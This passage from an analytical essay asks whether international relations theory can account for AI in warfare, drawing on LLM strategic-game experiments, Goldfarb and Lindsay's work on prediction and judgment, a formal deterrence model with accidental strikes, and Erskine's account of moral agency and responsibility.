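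Such a flexible theory rules out very little. Lindsay himself calls the implications of AI "extremely ambiguous". If robots can make war more or less likely depending on four quantities that nobody has measured, it is hard to imagine a war that would prove the theory wrong.

Other theories make firmer predictions, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested several of them on language models. In each round, two players simultaneously chose either to attack or to do nothing. The game ended when either player attacked, or after ten rounds. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games of each of four versions, 320 games in all.

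| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Some realists expect more conflict when there are more powers. Game theorists expect cooperation to collapse when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Many liberals expect communication to help. The models matched all three expectations without fearing anything, which suggests that the theories describe situations and apply to whoever is in them.

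The higher war rate in three-player games supports keeping the theories, but less strongly than it seems to. A third player adds another chance of an attack, so the rate could rise even if the models behaved exactly as before. That can't explain the result for Anthropic's Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic two-player game but went to war in 30 per cent of three-player games. The larger difficulty, as in Payne's games, is that the models were trained on text about the theories. Google's Gemini wrote that it would use "backward induction", the textbook name for reasoning from the last round to the first.

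### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

People may also remain central to war because machines make them more useful. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the school next to it. As machines make prediction easier, an army has far more predictions and needs more human judgment to decide what to do about them.

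How far machines can take over depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well: supply, administration | Machines are risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgments | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay think most military operations fall towards the bottom right. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that commercial AI succeeds where institutions support it, and that few such institutions exist under anarchy. An army can't rely on contracts and courts as an online shop can, and its enemy tries to spoil its data.

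That enemy will also try to change the problem. If software becomes good at finding tanks, the enemy will stop using tanks, or will use disinformation and quarrels between allies to attack the people who make the judgments. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with more AI to last longer and settle less, whereas most writers on machine speed fear they will end too quickly.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how much judgment such software can require. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Spending ten minutes judging each target would have taken about 2,200 hours. A large staff could manage that, and Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect armed forces to employ one. But officers in a hurry can also spend less time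 on each target, so the amount of judgment may not increase even when judgment becomes more valuable.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument draws on a formal economic model in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgment complement each other only if judgment is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard judgment in war as notoriously difficult, so the model may give their argument the least support when it is applied to war.

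CSIS raises a different problem, that the line between a machine's predictions and a person's judgments will blur. That line has already moved a long way since 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay could attribute almost every success of AI to prediction. Language models now recommend one course of action over another, which in effect means weighing lives against territory and reputation, even if nobody decided how much each should count.

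### Adding delegation, speed and opacity

Chupilkin's games also support scholars who would amend the theories. Across all four versions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games and Sonnet in 32.5 per cent. That 64-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between the most peaceful and most warlike versions of the game. Knowing which model was playing was therefore at least as useful for predicting war as knowing the rules, and none of the old theories includes that variable.

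Hadfield and Leveringhaus (2023), in *Autonomous weaponry and IR theory*, take a cautious version of this position. They apply realism, liberalism and constructivism in turn to the question of how autonomous weapons affect states' ability and willingness to cooperate under anarchy. They find all three theories useful, but think the weapons test their limits and that the theories may have to change over time.

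The distinction between ability and willingness is a good place to start amending the theories. Most theories of cooperation focus on whether a government wants to keep its promises and assume that it can. In Leys's submersibles scenario, the American government wants to honour the ceasefire but cannot. A theory that covers only what governments want would not account for this case.

Delegation can enter deterrence theory as a single extra term. Suppose a government would gain *G* by crossing a line that its rival has drawn, and the rival's attack would cost it *D*. Let *r* be the chance of suffering the attack after crossing the line, and *e* the chance of suffering it anyway, because the rival's machines strike by mistake. Crossing the line is worth *G* − *r* × *D*, and holding back is worth −*e* × *D*. The government therefore holds back only if

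*G* < (*r* − *e*) × *D*

The usual theory of deterrence is the special case in which *e*, the chance that a government is punished by accident even though it complied, is zero. Suppose the damage from punishment, *D*, is 100, and automation raises *r*, the chance that defiance is punished, from 50 to 60 per cent but also raises *e* from zero to 15 per cent. The threat used to deter a government that stood to gain anything up to 50 from defiance. Now it deters only up to 45, although the rival is more certain to carry it out, because accidents reduce the difference between the expected damage from defying and from complying.

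The theories could include speed as the ratio of the time a machine needs to act to the time an authorised person needs to review the action. When the ratio is far below one, as in the strait, a leader's signals arrive too late to matter. Opacity, meaning how little others can learn about a machine's rules, would raise the reaction term in Richardson's equations, because a worried neighbour plans for a larger force than the one it can count.

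The most ambitious attempt to amend the theories shows how hard it is to measure a state's power in AI. Ndzendze and Marwala set out to update nine schools of thought where they saw a need. For realism, they built a model of the "AI balance of power" from each state's innovation score, number of AI patents and technology exports. In *Review*, an assessment of their book, Arsenault (2023) objects that patents are not alike. A state with 1,000 patents on warehouse robots would get the same score for patents as one with 1,000 on target recognition.

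Arsenault also finds the updates thin. In the chapter on liberalism, Ndzendze and Marwala report that AI and democracy seem to be negatively correlated, but do not explain how one would harm the other. In the chapter on constructivism, where the interaction between people and machines matters most, they hardly discuss it. But Arsenault welcomes their advice to combine explanations from several schools, since no single school covers everything AI does.

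The Armenian diplomat and scholar Vrezh Kardumyan concludes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations* (2025) that AI requires either new theories or substantial changes to the existing ones. He describes the existing paradigms as centred on human beings, and gives the example of realists who trace conflict to human egoism. That is fair to Morgenthau, but Waltz had already explained conflict without relying on human nature.

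Amending the theories is also risky, because a theory that gains a variable after every surprise will eventually fit any outcome. Delegation, speed and opacity are worth adding only if researchers measure them before a crisis and use them to predict how it will go.

### Replacing the human decision-maker

Scholars who want new theories think that adding variables doesn't correct the main mistake in the existing ones. Arsenault cites a 2017 chapter in which Ryan Kiggins asked whether automated decision-making would cause a crisis in international relations theory. Kiggins argued that the rival schools, though they disagree about nearly everything, all try to explain what people decide. Governments now collect more data than anyone can read, so they let software analyse it and increasingly act on the results. The theories would then explain a part of the process that matters less every year.

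On this view, automated systems are actors in world politics and theorists must account for them. As Arsenault notes, this challenges classical realists, who rely on human nature, and structural realists, for whom unitary states are almost the only actors. Johnson's claim that deterrence theory would be redundant in a crisis run by machines fits this view.

Kiggins was right about military practice, since software now filters much of what commanders see, but the theoretical conclusion does not follow so easily. Waltz's selection argument does not depend on a human decision-maker, and the theories based on human fear and calculation still apply to the leaders who start and end wars.

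A subtler version drops the idea that either the person or the machine decides. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that action belongs to networks of people and things. A speed bump, for example, has no intentions, but it does a police officer's job of making drivers slow down. *Still ‘The Human Thing’?* uses Latour's theory to ask whether people will gain or lose agency when they share the battlefield with machines.

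Hendrik Huelss applies a similar idea to norms in *Norms are what machines make of them*, whose title adapts Wendt's famous line about anarchy and states. He argues that autonomous weapons may change how people make decisions, and with that the standards of what is appropriate. The weapons need not be fully autonomous to have this effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, Bode and Huelss argue that human-machine interaction itself increasingly compromises human control.

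The *Vincennes* shootdown suits this approach well because the crew contradicted correct information from their computer. The cause was how people under stress used a particular set of screens. A researcher would miss it by studying only the computer, which would show no fault, or only the crew, without considering how the information reached them.

But if every part of a network acts, it is difficult to say which part made the difference. A theory of screens and crews may explain why a ship fired without explaining why it was in the Persian Gulf. The ship's presence there has to be explained by American and Iranian interests, and so by the older theories.

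Technology companies, as well as machines, are candidates for a place beside states. Kardumyan quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who holds that a handful of these companies now rival states in geopolitical influence. Erskine and Miller add that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to provide their models for American defence and security work, and that dependence on such companies begins to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A defender of the principal-agent model would reply that the companies are still agents, though unusually powerful ones. A government can cancel their contracts, although that is a weak sanction if it has no other supplier.

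### Who answers for an attack that nobody ordered?

If people and machines act together, other governments will still want to know whom to blame. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) distinguishes three kinds of agent that such arguments often confuse. She uses "moral agent" for anything that can understand what it is doing, reflect on its reasons and act accordingly, so that others can reasonably assign it duties and blame it for neglecting them.

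| Kind of agent | Examples | Can it have duties? | Do others owe it moral concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Soldiers, presidents, most adult citizens | Yes | Yes, because people can suffer |
| Institutional | Most states, companies, NATO | Yes | No, only the people inside it |
| Synthetic | None yet | No existing machine can | No |

For Erskine, a state can be blamed because it has procedures for gathering information, reaching a decision that may differ from what any of its members wanted, carrying it out, and changing its own rules when things go badly. It does not have to be conscious, since no state is. The G7 group of rich democracies lacks such procedures, so Erskine would blame its members instead.

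Machines do not meet a requirement that Erskine calls reflexive autonomy. A Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot without help, but it cannot examine its own program, reject it and act for reasons of its own. She describes this ability to operate without help as autonomy only "in a very weak sense".

The boat that fired a missile in the strait therefore cannot be held responsible for doing so, but the state that owns it can, because it sent armed vessels with those rules into disputed water. The admiral who approved the rules and anyone who ignored a warning about them can also be held responsible. International law already holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they act against orders.

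Using a machine does not reduce anyone's share of responsibility. Erskine argues that when several people deliberately produce a result together, each is no less responsible because others took part, and that a tool is not a participant. If software helps a soldier see and decide better, others should expect more of the soldier.

An operator with two seconds to judge a drone has better information than a sailor with binoculars but much less freedom to choose. Erskine accepts that people can be blamed only if they were free to act. Most of the responsibility should therefore fall on whoever decided that two seconds was enough time.

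People readily treat machines as more than tools. Erskine recounts the trial of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept crawling. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. An officer who can pity such a machine may also let one take the blame. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, happens to discourage shifting blame in this way. Before the operator decides whether to fire, it broadcasts a warning that ends "or we'll shoot!", and the "we" reminds operators that they are involved.

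If people do hand over responsibility in this way, a norm of restraint can weaken without anyone arguing against it. Soldiers may still believe that they must spare civilians but assume that the software is doing so. Constructivists usually look for a norm's decline in what people say about it, so they could miss this kind of decline. This is a better reason to revise constructivism than the suggestion that machines have become moral agents.

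Erskine concludes that international relations theory is "not (yet) fit for 21st-century purpose", partly because many theorists model the state on an idealised person who is unitary, independent and perfectly rational. AI comes closer to that ideal than states or people do. Chupilkin's experiments support this. Every game that AI players played with a known last round ended in war, as the theory predicts, whereas people in similar experiments often cooperate until shortly before the end.

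Erskine's test has become harder to apply because language models can now criticise and rewrite their own answers, which looks like reflection. Erskine and Miller maintain that the models only imitate it, but there is no agreed way to tell the difference. Erskine leaves open whether a machine could ever qualify. She warns that such a machine might not share human reasons for restraint, since it would feel no pain and would gain nothing from being shown mercy in return. Until a machine does qualify, blaming the software would mainly protect the people who chose to use it.

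### Predictions on which they differ

Scholars can describe almost any new idea as an amendment to an existing theory, so this dispute is partly about labels. But the three positions also lead to different expectations about armed forces and crises.

| Position | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | States with similar power, stakes and costs behave alike whichever software they use | A government's crisis behaviour changes when it changes its software and nothing else |
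| Amend | Between similar states, crises escalate more often as machines take more decisions faster than people can review them | Escalation is just as common when people review every decision |
| Replace | Separate tests of people and machines do not predict what they will do together | Their joint decisions follow from how each performs alone |

The prediction that would support keeping the theories is the hardest to test outside a simulation, because governments rarely change only their software. Testing the prediction that would support amending them would require records of many incidents, including how long each review took. The register of failures and near misses proposed in the US Senate committee's draft could supply some of these records if Congress passes the draft and the Pentagon lets researchers see the entries.

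The prediction that would support replacing the theories is easier to test. Suppose officers and software each wrongly identify a civilian vehicle as a target 10 per cent of the time, and a strike needs both to agree. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles they assess should be struck. If officers simply accept what the software proposes, the figure is 10 per cent. A figure near 10 per cent would not show that the theories need replacing, because someone could amend them by adding deference as a variable. To show that, researchers would have to keep the officers and the software the same, change only how they share the work, and find that the error rate changes in ways a fixed level of deference cannot explain.
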